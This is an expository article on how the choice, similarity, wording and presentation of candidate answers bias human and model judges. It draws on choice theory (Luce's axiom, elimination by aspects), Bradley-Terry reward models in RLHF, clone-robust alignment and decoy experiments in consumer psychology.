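# How the Construction of Candidate Answer Sets Biases Human and Model Judges

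## What a candidate answer set is and who writes it

A candidate answer set, or candidate set, is the list of answers that a judge sees and may choose from. The judge can be a person or an AI model, and the task may be to pick the best answer, rank all of them or score each one. The option writer is whoever or whatever draws up the list, such as an examiner, a paid worker, a language model (a program that produces text) or a procedure that selects from stored answers. Developers test, compare and train AI systems largely through such judgments, so the option writer's decisions can change what developers conclude about a system and what they train it to do, even when the wording of the judged answer stays the same.

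### One question, four candidate sets

Suppose a judge is asked which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and is given two options, nitrogen and granite. The judge correctly picks nitrogen, which makes up about 78 percent of dry air. This shows very little about the judge's knowledge of the atmosphere, because anyone who knows that granite is a rock would pick nitrogen, including a judge who believes that air is mostly oxygen.

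If oxygen, which makes up about 21 percent of air, replaces granite, the judge with the mistaken belief picks oxygen. Picking nitrogen is therefore some evidence that a judge can tell the two gases apart. One pick is weak evidence, because a judge who knows nothing about air will choose nitrogen half the time. Picking nitrogen also doesn't show whether the judge would have thought of it without seeing it on the list.

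If the writer keeps both options and adds a third, "the gas that the human body takes from each breath", the list has three options but only two different answers, because the third is oxygen in other words. An added copy or paraphrase of this kind is a clone. A judge who guesses among the options now picks nitrogen one time in three instead of one time in two, although the judge knows no less than before. Another judge may take the repetition as a hint that oxygen is right. A third, practised in exams, may reason that two options with the same meaning cannot both be the single right answer, rule them out, and choose nitrogen without knowing anything about the atmosphere.

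Finally, the set might contain only oxygen and carbon dioxide, which makes up about 0.04 percent of the air. A judge who has to choose will probably pick oxygen, which is sensible because it is the better of the two answers. But that choice shows only that the judge ranks oxygen above carbon dioxide. Unless the set includes a way to answer "neither", a judge who knows that the answer is nitrogen will make the same choice as one who believes it is oxygen.

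### Formats of choosing

The vocabulary for the parts of a question comes from exam writing. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps produce the licensing exams for doctors in the United States, calls a wrong option a "distractor". Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, add that distractors should be plausible. Distractors need not be wholly wrong. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) gives the example of a man with spreading weakness in his limbs and five possible diagnoses, all somewhat likely. The right answer is the most likely of the five, so even in a well-made exam, "right" can mean "best of those listed".

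In a closed format, the judge or test-taker selects from listed options. In an open format, they answer without seeing any options. One example is what Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, calls a completion item: a bare question with a space for the reply. Some questions work in both formats. NBME tells its question writers to cover the options and check that a test-taker could still usually answer. "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails this check because it is too vague to answer without the list.

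Open and closed formats can be quite different operations for a language model. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compares the two. In the open format, the model generates its answer piece by piece. In the paper's closed format, software computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and selects the most probable one, without the model writing anything. This method can select an answer the model would almost never have written, as long as the other listed answers are even less probable.

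Judges mostly evaluate longer answers in one of two ways. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it on a fixed scale, such as the 1 to 7 scale used in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). The other answers in the set cannot affect a pointwise score, because the judge never sees them, but they still affect which answer ranks highest.

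In best-of-n selection, a system produces n answers to one question, a judge selects one, and the user receives it. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If a judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. If the first answer is removed from the pool, even a perfect judge cannot do better than 0.70.

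### Where candidate sets occur in AI work

Multiple-choice tests came to AI from education, and so did many of the people who write their options. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes basing distractors, or wrong options, on misconceptions that came up in interviews with students. Two or three good distractors were easy to write, but a fourth was hard. For other tests, the options are written by crowdworkers, whom researchers pay online for small tasks. Increasingly, models write them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to expand exam questions from four options to ten. Some of the options meant to be wrong were actually correct. A second model flagged possible cases and human experts removed the ones they confirmed, which is part of why 17 percent of the finished questions have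 fewer than ten options.

In model-graded comparisons, the systems being tested write the candidate answers. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that Tripathi and colleagues use, comes with answers from six language models to each question, and a judge model compares them. Whoever runs the comparison chooses which answers are compared, even when the judges are people. On Arena, a public website, a user types a question and votes between two models' answers, but the site picks the two models. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) notes that the site must balance collecting data on many models against annoying users with weak answers. Researchers can also separate the writing from the judging entirely, as in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), where one model generates pools of eight candidates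 and another ranks them.

Verdicts on candidate sets can be used as training data as well as for measurement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this kind, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes it in four steps. First, human annotators rank different outputs of a language model. Second, the designers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, they use the result to build a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, they train the language model by rewarding it for outputs that score well, so that it becomes more likely to produce them. In a cheaper variant, another language model replaces the human annotators.

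The usual formula for the reward model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, shows what such rankings leave out. If two answers have rewards a and b, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between a and b, so adding ten to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore show how far apart two answers are, but not how good either one is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, makes this point in general form. Two terrible answers can produce the same label as two excellent ones. Lambert (2025), in a book also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Lambert also explains that developers want comparisons between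 answers from the model they are training or its close relatives, so that model usually generates the answers used to train it.

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, or over one answer, before a less able judge. In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer. The experimenters may fix the answers beforehand or let the systems choose them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related setup, in which two advocate models argue a legal case and a judge model has to name the party that should prevail. The judge has two candidate answers because the dispute has two parties.

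### What an option writer controls

An option writer decides which answers to include, how similar they are, how they are worded, and how they are presented to the judge. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can choose a good response to a student's difficult behaviour, uses a procedure that involves all four decisions. Software retrieves teaching strategies from other cases, and a model selects three that are plausible but wrong for the current case. The procedure excludes strategies from the same source paper or the same category of student to keep the options distinct. The model then rewrites all four options, including the correct one, to match in vocabulary, length and tone. Finally, software shuffles the options and labels them A to D.

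The choice of candidate answers matters most obviously when the right one is missing, but the choice of wrong answers matters too. For a trivia question that asks for a European country, Hangya and colleagues show two sets of distractors. One is borrowed at random from other questions (an American football team, ballet, the number 6), and the other consists of three European countries. Only the second set requires any knowledge of the subject. *A review of multiple-choice item-writing guidelines for classroom assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) lists absurd options among the clues to the right answer.

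Similarity among options is harder to manage, because both too little and too much of it can give the answer away. NBME wants options that experts could rank along a single dimension, such as more and less likely diagnoses. NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, also warns in its *Guidelines Checklist Handout* (2022) against overlapping options and what it calls convergence. Convergence occurs when an author makes distractors by altering one detail of the right answer at a time. The right answer then shares more words with the other options than any distractor does, so a test-taker can find it by counting shared words.

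Wording can favour an option without changing its content. The same NCCPA checklist mentions the right answer that stands out as the longest and most detailed, presumably because its writer took care to make it strictly true. The equivalent in free-form answers is a distractor feature, which Tripathi and colleagues define as an appealing trait irrelevant to the criterion, such as a confident tone when the judge is checking formatting. Unlike a distractor, which is a whole wrong option, a distractor feature can appear in any answer, right or wrong.

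Presentation covers the number of options, their order, their labels, and the ways to decline to choose. A random guess is right 33 percent of the time with three options and 10 percent with ten. Haladyna still recommends three for classroom tests, arguing that students rarely pick the fourth and fifth. Arena's users can decline to pick a winner by voting for a tie or for "both bad". Lambert describes a five-point scale for annotators, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no middle. An annotator who sees no difference between two answers has to lean one way on the eight-point scale, and the training data will record a preference.

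### Bias, random inconsistency and kinds of evidence

Judges also contradict themselves at random. An examiner may mark the same essay differently on two days, and a language model that chooses its words partly at random may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. These inconsistencies don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so averaging over many verdicts reduces their effect. Bias is a steady shift caused by something irrelevant to the criterion, and averaging doesn't remove it. A judge who always picks the first answer on the list is completely consistent, but those verdicts are useless because they don't depend on the quality of the answers.

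A change in the verdicts suggests bias when the preference between the same two answers shifts with their order, a flourish in the wording, or the addition of a third option. The condition that a third option should not change the odds between the other two is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Some changes only reflect a harder question. For example, replacing granite with oxygen will lower the share of correct picks among judges with patchy knowledge.

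A judge's verdicts can change because of noise as well as bias. Suppose a judge picks answer X over answer Y with probability p, regardless of order, and each verdict is an independent draw. If the judge sees the pair in both orders, the two verdicts will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this ceiling to rule out simple noise about the content as the cause when more than half of a judge's verdicts reverse with the order. A lower reversal rate alone does not distinguish bias from noise. More generally, researchers can count the verdicts that change after an edit and subtract the number expected by chance, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) does. If a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, almost no changes are expected by chance, so even a handful is significant.

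Several kinds of evidence bear on how option writers affect verdicts. Formal choice theory derives what must happen if judges follow certain assumptions, but cannot show that any judge does. Experiments on people and controlled tests of model judges hold the answers fixed and change one feature of the set, which allows a causal conclusion, though the sets are often rather artificial. Audits of existing tests find clues left by real option writers that a model could use, but do not prove that it used them. Comparisons of open and closed formats change the task and the grading along with the options. Studies of people choosing from machine-supplied options are closer to ordinary use, but it is harder to know what those people would have written unaided. Debate experiments present answers with arguments for them, so the effect of the set is difficult to separate from the effect of persuasion.

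## What choice theory predicts when options are added or copied

In choice theory, economists and psychologists model how people pick from a list. Their models predict how adding or copying an option will change a judge's verdicts. One of these models, from 1959, also underlies the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

### Luce's choice axiom

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a fixed positive strength for a given judge, and that the judge picks options in proportion to their strengths. If S is the set of options on the list and v_i is the strength of option i, the probability of picking i is

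P(i | S) = v_i / Σ v_j, where the sum runs over every option j in S.

Suppose answer A has strength 2 and answer B has strength 1. The judge picks A from the pair with probability 2/3. If the option writer adds an unrelated answer C of strength 1, the probability of A falls to 1/2 and that of B falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Both have lost ground, but A is still twice as likely as B. Under Luce's formula this holds for any list, because the sums cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

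P(A | S) / P(B | S) = v_A / v_B.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the other options, as IIA requires. An added option can still lower the probability of A under IIA, as long as it lowers the probability of B by the same proportion.

In their review of research on preferences, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) distinguish Luce's IIA from a weaker condition that psychologists test more often. The weaker condition requires only that adding an option not reverse the order of two others. If adding C lowers the odds of A over B from 2 to 1.5, the judge has violated Luce's IIA but not the weaker condition, because A is still favored.

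Luce knew that the axiom was too simple. According to a tribute in Decision Science News, he deliberately left out similarity between options and offered the axiom as an elegant theory with testable consequences, not as the correct one.

### Adding a copy

Suppose the option writer adds B′, an exact copy of B, also with strength 1. Luce's formula does not account for similarity, so A's probability falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it would with any other new option of that strength, although the judge still has only two different answers to choose from. If the list contains B n times, A's probability is 2/(2 + n), which is 1/6 when n is 10.

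Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a process that avoids this result. Each option is a set of aspects, or features, and each aspect has a weight. The judge draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. The judge repeats this step until one option remains. In the example, A has an aspect of weight 2, while B and B′ share an aspect of weight 1. With probability 2/3, the judge draws A's aspect and picks A. Otherwise, the judge draws the shared aspect, eliminates A, and chooses at random between B and B′, which are identical. A keeps its probability of 2/3, and B and B′ get 1/6 each.

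Log-odds show clearly how the models differ. Before we add the copy B′, the log-odds of A against B are ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Afterward, we can compare A with B alone or with B and B′ pooled.

| Model | P(A) | P(B) | P(B′) | Shift, A against B | Shift, A against B and B′ pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −ln 2 (−0.69) |
| Elimination by aspects, exact copy | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | +ln 2 (+0.69) | 0 |
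| Elimination by aspects, half-shared | 4/7 | 3/14 | 3/14 | +0.29 | −0.41 |

The last row describes a loose paraphrase. B and B′ share an aspect of weight 1/2, and each has its own aspect of weight 1/2. The total weight is 3.5, so the probability of A is 2/3.5, or 4/7. If B and B′ shared nothing, the total would be 4 and the probability of A would be 1/2, the same as under Luce's formula. In this sense, Luce's formula is the special case in which no options overlap. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show formally that the multinomial logit, the standard statistical version of Luce's model, is a special case of elimination by aspects.

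The multinomial logit also helps to explain why Luce's formula goes wrong with copies. In that model, an option's appeal on a given occasion is a fixed value plus a random error, and the judge picks the option with the greatest appeal. Luce's formula follows if the errors are independent and have a particular distribution. Independence gives B′ its own chance of being overrated, but a judge who overrates B by mistake will probably overrate its copy for the same reason.

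The clone case complicates the use of IIA as a test for bias. If a judge obeys IIA, the option writer can lower A's chance of being chosen by repeating its rival. Elimination by aspects avoids this and gives the more sensible verdict, but it violates IIA. When a judge violates IIA, we learn that the list affects the odds, but whether that is a fault depends on what the writer added.

### Debreu's objection

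The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of copies in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, as Rieskamp and colleagues retell it, a music lover is somewhat more likely to choose a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony than one of the Debussy quartet. The shop then adds a second recording of the Eighth by the same orchestra under another conductor. The two Beethoven recordings split the choices that would have gone to one, and Debussy becomes the most likely single choice. Luce's formula cannot produce this reversal because it gives each option a fixed strength, so a recording that is more likely to be chosen than Debussy in a pair must also be more likely in a longer list.

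In the better-known version, as Blavatskyy (2023) states it, a traveller can take a car or a blue bus. Adding a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one halves the probability of the blue bus and leaves the probability of the car unchanged.

In a numerical variant from Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014), three buses differ only in colour, and a traveller choosing between any one of them and a train takes the bus with probability 0.6. Luce's formula therefore gives each bus a strength of 3 and the train a strength of 2, so with all three buses available it predicts that the traveller takes the train with probability 2/11, or 18 percent. A traveller who ignores colour would instead take the train 40 percent of the time and each bus 20 percent. These choices violate even the weaker form of IIA, because the traveller picks each bus more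 often than the train when only those two are available, but less often when all four options are.

Gul and colleagues repair Luce's formula by applying it to attributes first. The traveller chooses between "bus" and "train" with weights 3 and 2, and then picks among the options that have the chosen attribute. Their model also covers options that partly overlap. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and two smaller airlines fly to one each. If the traveller chooses the large airline over either small one with probability 3/4, Luce's formula predicts a probability of 3/5 when all three are available. The attribute rule predicts 1/2, because the two small airlines together offer exactly what the large one does. An answer that combines the points of two others overlaps with them in a similar way.

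They also point out that whether two options are duplicates depends on who is choosing. A red bus and a blue bus are different options to a traveller who cares about colour. Likewise, two answers that differ only in a citation are duplicates to a judge who skips citations, but not to one who checks them. An option writer therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether a judge will treat two similar answers as duplicates.

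### Effects that violate IIA, and effects that also violate regularity

Choice theorists use a second condition, regularity, to separate mild effects of the list from stranger ones. Regularity means that adding an option cannot raise the probability of any option already there:

P(A | S) ≥ P(A | S with C added).

Luce's formula satisfies regularity because a new option only makes the denominator larger. Regularity also holds in any model where each option's appeal is random, the judge picks the option with the highest appeal, and the list doesn't alter the appeals. This is because an answer that beats every rival on a list of four also beats every rival on a shorter version of the list that still includes it.

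The clone case violates IIA but not regularity. B's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and A's stays the same, so neither share rises. The new option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles, a pattern Tversky called the similarity effect.

The compromise effect usually belongs with it. Suppose a cheap camera and a mid-priced one each get half of the choices. After the shop adds an expensive camera, the mid-priced one gets 45 percent, the cheap one 30 and the expensive one 25. The mid-priced camera is now chosen more often than the cheap one, which violates IIA, but neither camera's share has risen. If the mid-priced camera's share had risen above 50 percent, the result would have violated regularity too.

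Decoys violate both conditions. In an example from Rieskamp and colleagues, one laptop weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, and a second weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. The decoy is a third laptop that weighs 3.5 pounds and also has a 13-inch display. It is lighter than the first laptop but heavier than the second. Few people have any reason to buy the decoy, yet adding it can raise the probability that someone chooses the second laptop. Experimenters have found this effect with products, gambles and job applicants.

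Any such rise also violates Luce's IIA. If the odds among the original options stayed fixed, a rise in one option's probability would require a rise in all the others, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The weaker form of IIA, which requires only that the original options keep their order, can still hold when a decoy is added. For instance, a judge who chose the second laptop 60 percent of the time might choose it 70 percent of the time after the addition.

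Researchers can therefore learn more from testing regularity than from testing for a similarity effect. If they find only a similarity effect, they can still assume that each answer has its own appeal, independent of the other options, as long as they allow errors on similar answers to be correlated. But if adding an option raises the probability that the judge chooses another, the list must have changed how the judge values the answers. Neither Luce's formula nor elimination by aspects can explain that increase.

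### The same axiom in reward models

The Bradley-Terry formula is Luce's formula for two options, with each strength v written as e^r, where r is the reward. The log-odds of choosing one answer over another therefore equal the difference between their rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, developers fit the rewards by maximising the average log-probability of the recorded preferences.

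An annotator comparing two answers sees no third answer that could act as a decoy. The axiom is still present in the assumption that each answer has one reward, whatever its opponent. Under this assumption, odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, then A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time.

People's choices do not always follow this rule. Rieskamp and colleagues report an experiment with three gambles of nearly equal expected value, which offered a 29 percent chance of $3, a 5 percent chance of $17.50 and a 9 percent chance of $9.70. People preferred the $3 gamble to the $17.50 gamble 59 percent of the time, and the $17.50 gamble to the $9.70 gamble 72 percent of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that they would prefer the $3 gamble to the $9.70 gamble 79 percent of the time, but they did so only 51 percent of the time.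 One explanation is that the $17.50 and $9.70 gambles have similar chances of winning, so people focus on the difference in prizes and the $17.50 gamble looks much better. A model that assigns each option a single reward cannot represent this effect of the other option on attention.

### Near-duplicate answers when annotators disagree

A group can violate Luce's axiom even when every member obeys it. Suppose half of all car buyers want luxury and half want a low price. A new cheap car will take buyers from the existing cheap car and almost none from the luxury one. The same thing happens when annotators want different things from an answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) works out how this affects reward models.

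They explain that standard fitting ranks answers by their average win rate. To calculate an answer's average win rate, we take the share of annotators who prefer it to each answer in the candidate set, count one half for the comparison with itself, and average the results. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the set.

An example with two groups of annotators shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 70 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 30 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone reports these preferences without error. Then A beats B 70 percent of the time, A beats C 70 percent of the time, and B always beats C. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as 0.5, A has an average win rate of (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 0.633, and ranks ahead of B, which averages (0.3 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.600.

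Now someone adds a copy of C. A gains another opponent that it beats 70 percent of the time, while B gains one that it always beats.

| Answer | Average win rate, three answers | With a clone of C | With the clone, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.267 |

B now comes first, although no annotator has changed their mind and 70 percent still prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures, without the usual penalty on large rewards, puts A ahead of B by 0.16 nats before the copy and behind by 0.27 nats after it. The fitted probability that an annotator prefers A to B falls from 54 percent to 43 percent. Neither matches the true 70 percent, because no single set of rewards can fit a population that disagrees in this way. If all annotators' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the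 same rewards, those rewards would fit every comparison exactly, and adding a copy of an answer would not change the gaps between the answers' rewards, apart from a small effect of the penalty.

Procaccia and colleagues prove their general result with a similar case, in which three groups make noisy choices and a clone of the least popular answer changes the winner. To fix this, they propose weighting the answers. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. When a near-duplicate is added, it and the original split roughly the weight the original had alone. In the table above, C and its copy get 1/6 each while A and B keep 1/3 each, which restores the original win rates.

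They prove that, with this weighting, the effect of adding a copy on every fitted reward shrinks to zero as the copy gets closer to the original. The proof assumes that annotators value nearby answers similarly and that the data reflect the true share of annotators who prefer each answer in each pair. They also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write the answers and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, answers about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but answers about art had the highest after they added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed.

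The demonstration shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers built clones into the data and say that it does not show how common clones are in practice. The repair also depends on the measure of distance. Whether two answers are duplicates depends on the judge, so the measure may place two answers close together that annotators see as different. The repair also gives a large weight to an unusual answer that is far from all the others, even if nobody wants answers of that kind.

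Reweighting also cannot recover information that the comparisons do not contain. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average reward of a divided population, even from unlimited comparisons. For example, in one population everyone favours B over A by 0.69 nats. In another, half favour B by 4.6 nats and half favour A by 0.65. Both populations choose A one time in three, so their data look identical, but the average preference for B is 0.69 nats in the first and almost 2 in the second.

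### Mistaking what a person could have chosen

So far, the person fitting the model has known which options the judge compared. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study a learner that is wrong about this. In their example, a robot watches someone shop for peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper saw both, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

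The error comes from the denominator of Luce's formula. The robot in their model assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the rewards. Suppose it thinks a shopper is equally likely to prefer flashy packs or good value, and expects either kind of shopper to pick their favourite nine times in ten. The shopper then buys the flashy pack. If the assumed set contains both packs, this purchase raises the probability that the shopper prefers flashy packs from 0.5 to 0.9. If the assumed set contains only the flashy pack, the probability stays at 0.5, because either kind of shopper would have bought the only pack they saw.

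Freedman and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into five classes. The letter in each label shows whether the best option in either set was available to the person (A) or existed only in the learner's assumed set (B). The number shows how the assumed set compares with the real one. To measure the harm, they simulated a person demonstrating routes across four small grid worlds containing lava, and a robot that learned from the demonstrations. Regret is how much worse the robot performed than if it had known the real choice set. Negative regret means the mistake helped.

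| Class | Set that the learner assumes | Was the best option available to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only part of the real set | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | The whole real set and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Part of the real set and other options | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | The whole real set and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Part of the real set and other options | No | 2.059 |

A2 can help because the person's choice is the best option in both sets. The learner wrongly assumes that the person considered and rejected the extra options, but the person would have rejected them anyway, so the learner's inference about the person's values is correct.

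The mistakes in the A classes can cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same option from the real set and the assumed set, and if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the two swapped. Swapping the sets turns an A2 mistake into an A1 mistake with the opposite regret, so A1 and A2 mistakes cancel in expectation when they are equally common. Swapping an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so under the same conditions A3 has zero expected regret on its own. Individual A3 cases in the simulation still had regrets from about −1.1 to 1.2.

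The earlier question about the atmosphere, which listed only oxygen and carbon dioxide, shows why the B classes are worse. Suppose a judge who knows the answer is nitrogen picks oxygen. A learner that assumes nitrogen was also listed makes a B2 mistake. It correctly infers that the judge ranks oxygen above carbon dioxide, but wrongly infers that the judge ranks oxygen above nitrogen. A learner that assumes the list was oxygen and nitrogen makes a B3 mistake and draws only the wrong conclusion. In the simulation, a person with two bad routes available chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that all the alternatives were shorter and safer, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of the truth.

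Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. They base this advice on toy worlds with mostly random choice sets, and assuming a large set can still produce B2 mistakes. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had considered a wider set, and this plausible difference produced a regret of 0.67.

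Preference datasets usually record both answers in a comparison, so a developer who fits rewards to the pairs knows the choice set. But a developer who discards the rejected answers and trains a model to imitate the chosen ones can mistake the answer annotators preferred of the two for the answer they would have asked for if they could have had any.

### What theory cannot settle

None of these models predicts how large the effects are in real judges. Under elimination by aspects, adding a paraphrase of B can shift the pooled log-odds by between −ln 2 and 0, depending on how much the judge thinks the two answers share. The theory does not specify that overlap for a particular judge. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a commercial decision model and found that it fell between the two extremes. Regularity gives no range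 for decoys and predicts only that adding one should not raise the probability of choosing an existing option.

Rieskamp and colleagues note that some more flexible models can describe many kinds of similarity effect after seeing the data, but often cannot predict which one a new option will produce. The models that explain decoys also have free parameters, such as how strongly similar options compete. Researchers must estimate these from observed choices, and an estimate from shoppers choosing laptops may not hold for a language model grading essays.

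## Experiments with people: decoys, survey options and police lineups

Choice theory leaves open how much a list of options changes what people choose, but experiments have measured some of these effects. Many of the best-known experiments concern matters of taste, such as whether a shopper picks a cheap beer or a better one. Neither choice is wrong, so these experiments can show that the list changed the choice but not that it made the choice worse. In a police lineup, picking an innocent person is a mistake, so researchers can count how often witnesses make it.

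### The attraction effect

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Each option had two numerical attributes. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The decoy also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. The target was therefore clearly better than the decoy, but the competitor was not, because it cost more.

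The decoys attracted only about 2 percent of choices, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points in comparisons between groups of students. This violates regularity, the condition that a new option cannot make an existing one more popular. The effect was smaller when 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. They chose the target 56 percent of the time with a decoy and 53 percent without one. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers.

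The decoy's position also mattered. Decoys that widened the range on the target's weaker attribute, as the beer rated 40 did for quality, raised the target's share by 13 points, compared with 4 points for decoys that only added an intermediate value on its stronger attribute. A beer rated 30 worked no better than one rated 40, which counts against the explanation that a wider range makes the competitor's advantage look smaller. Alternatively, people may compare options in pairs and count the wins, which gives the target an easy win over the decoy. Or they may assume that every beer on the list has buyers, and take a second cheap beer as a sign that cheap beer is popular. Treating the list as evidence in this way can be sensible if its writer chose the options for a reason.

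Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found the same effect among 372 students. When they chose between a $1.90 beer and a better one at $2.80, 31 percent chose the cheaper beer. Its share rose to 43 percent when the list included a decoy inferior to it, and fell to 19 percent when the decoy was inferior to the $2.80 beer instead. Some students had to put their names on the questionnaire and expected their classmates to evaluate their choices. In this group, switching the decoy from one brand to its rival changed a brand's share by about 17 points more than it did among the other students. Simonson's explanation is that people who cannot settle a trade-off look for a reason they can defend, such as one option being clearly better than another.

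### Middle options, including unavailable ones

The same experiment tested the compromise effect, the tendency of people to choose an option more often when it lies between two others. Students chose among televisions that varied in price and picture quality. A $299 television took 48 percent of choices when the list also had a cheaper, worse one and a more expensive, better one, but only 23 percent when it was not in the middle. Across five kinds of product, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases. Expecting to justify the choice made little difference to this effect.

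Many of these comparisons are between a middle and an end position, so not all of the gains violate regularity. The apartment problem provides stronger evidence. Students split evenly between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition. When other students also read about a third apartment, which was 1 mile away but in worse condition and no longer available, 66 percent chose the 6-mile apartment. An option writer can therefore shift a judge's choice by including an answer that the judge cannot pick.

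### When the options are not numbers

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the attraction effect depends on describing options with numbers. They first ran 19 experiments with more natural options, such as drinks that people tasted, photographs of hotel rooms, and films. None produced an attraction effect. In one, people tasted cherry and grape versions of the soft drink Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a diluted grape version. The diluted drink lowered the share choosing normal grape from 53 to 39 percent, a fall just short of statistical significance. A bottled water with a repulsive name significantly reduced the share choosing the spring water it most resembled, from 70 to 52 percent.

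Because these experiments differ from the earlier ones in many ways besides the numbers, the researchers also kept the options the same and changed only the description. In the first gamble problem, people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 percent chance of $507. Some people read the chances as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. In the television problem, people saw the picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

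| Choice | How one attribute appeared | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| First gamble | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second gamble | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Second gamble | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Television | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| Television | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoy in the first gamble shifted the log-odds of the target against its competitor by about 0.9 nats with percentages and about 0.1 nats with the wheel. People could read the wheels well enough, since their average estimate of the 28 percent chance in a related experiment was 28 percent. When the researchers repeated the television experiment with about 4,000 web users, the fall with photographs did not recur, but the difference between numbers and photographs did.

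Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies, including replications of other people's work. They found a significant attraction effect in four of the five tests in which every attribute was a number, in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the other 27.

Defenders of the effect replied that many of these tests were not fair. Huber, Payne and Puto argued in 2014 that the effect requires people who are nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor, and who can easily see that the decoy is inferior. Simonson made a similar point in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. A weak grape drink will not change the preference of someone who strongly prefers cherry to grape, but the effect may still matter when preferences are weak.

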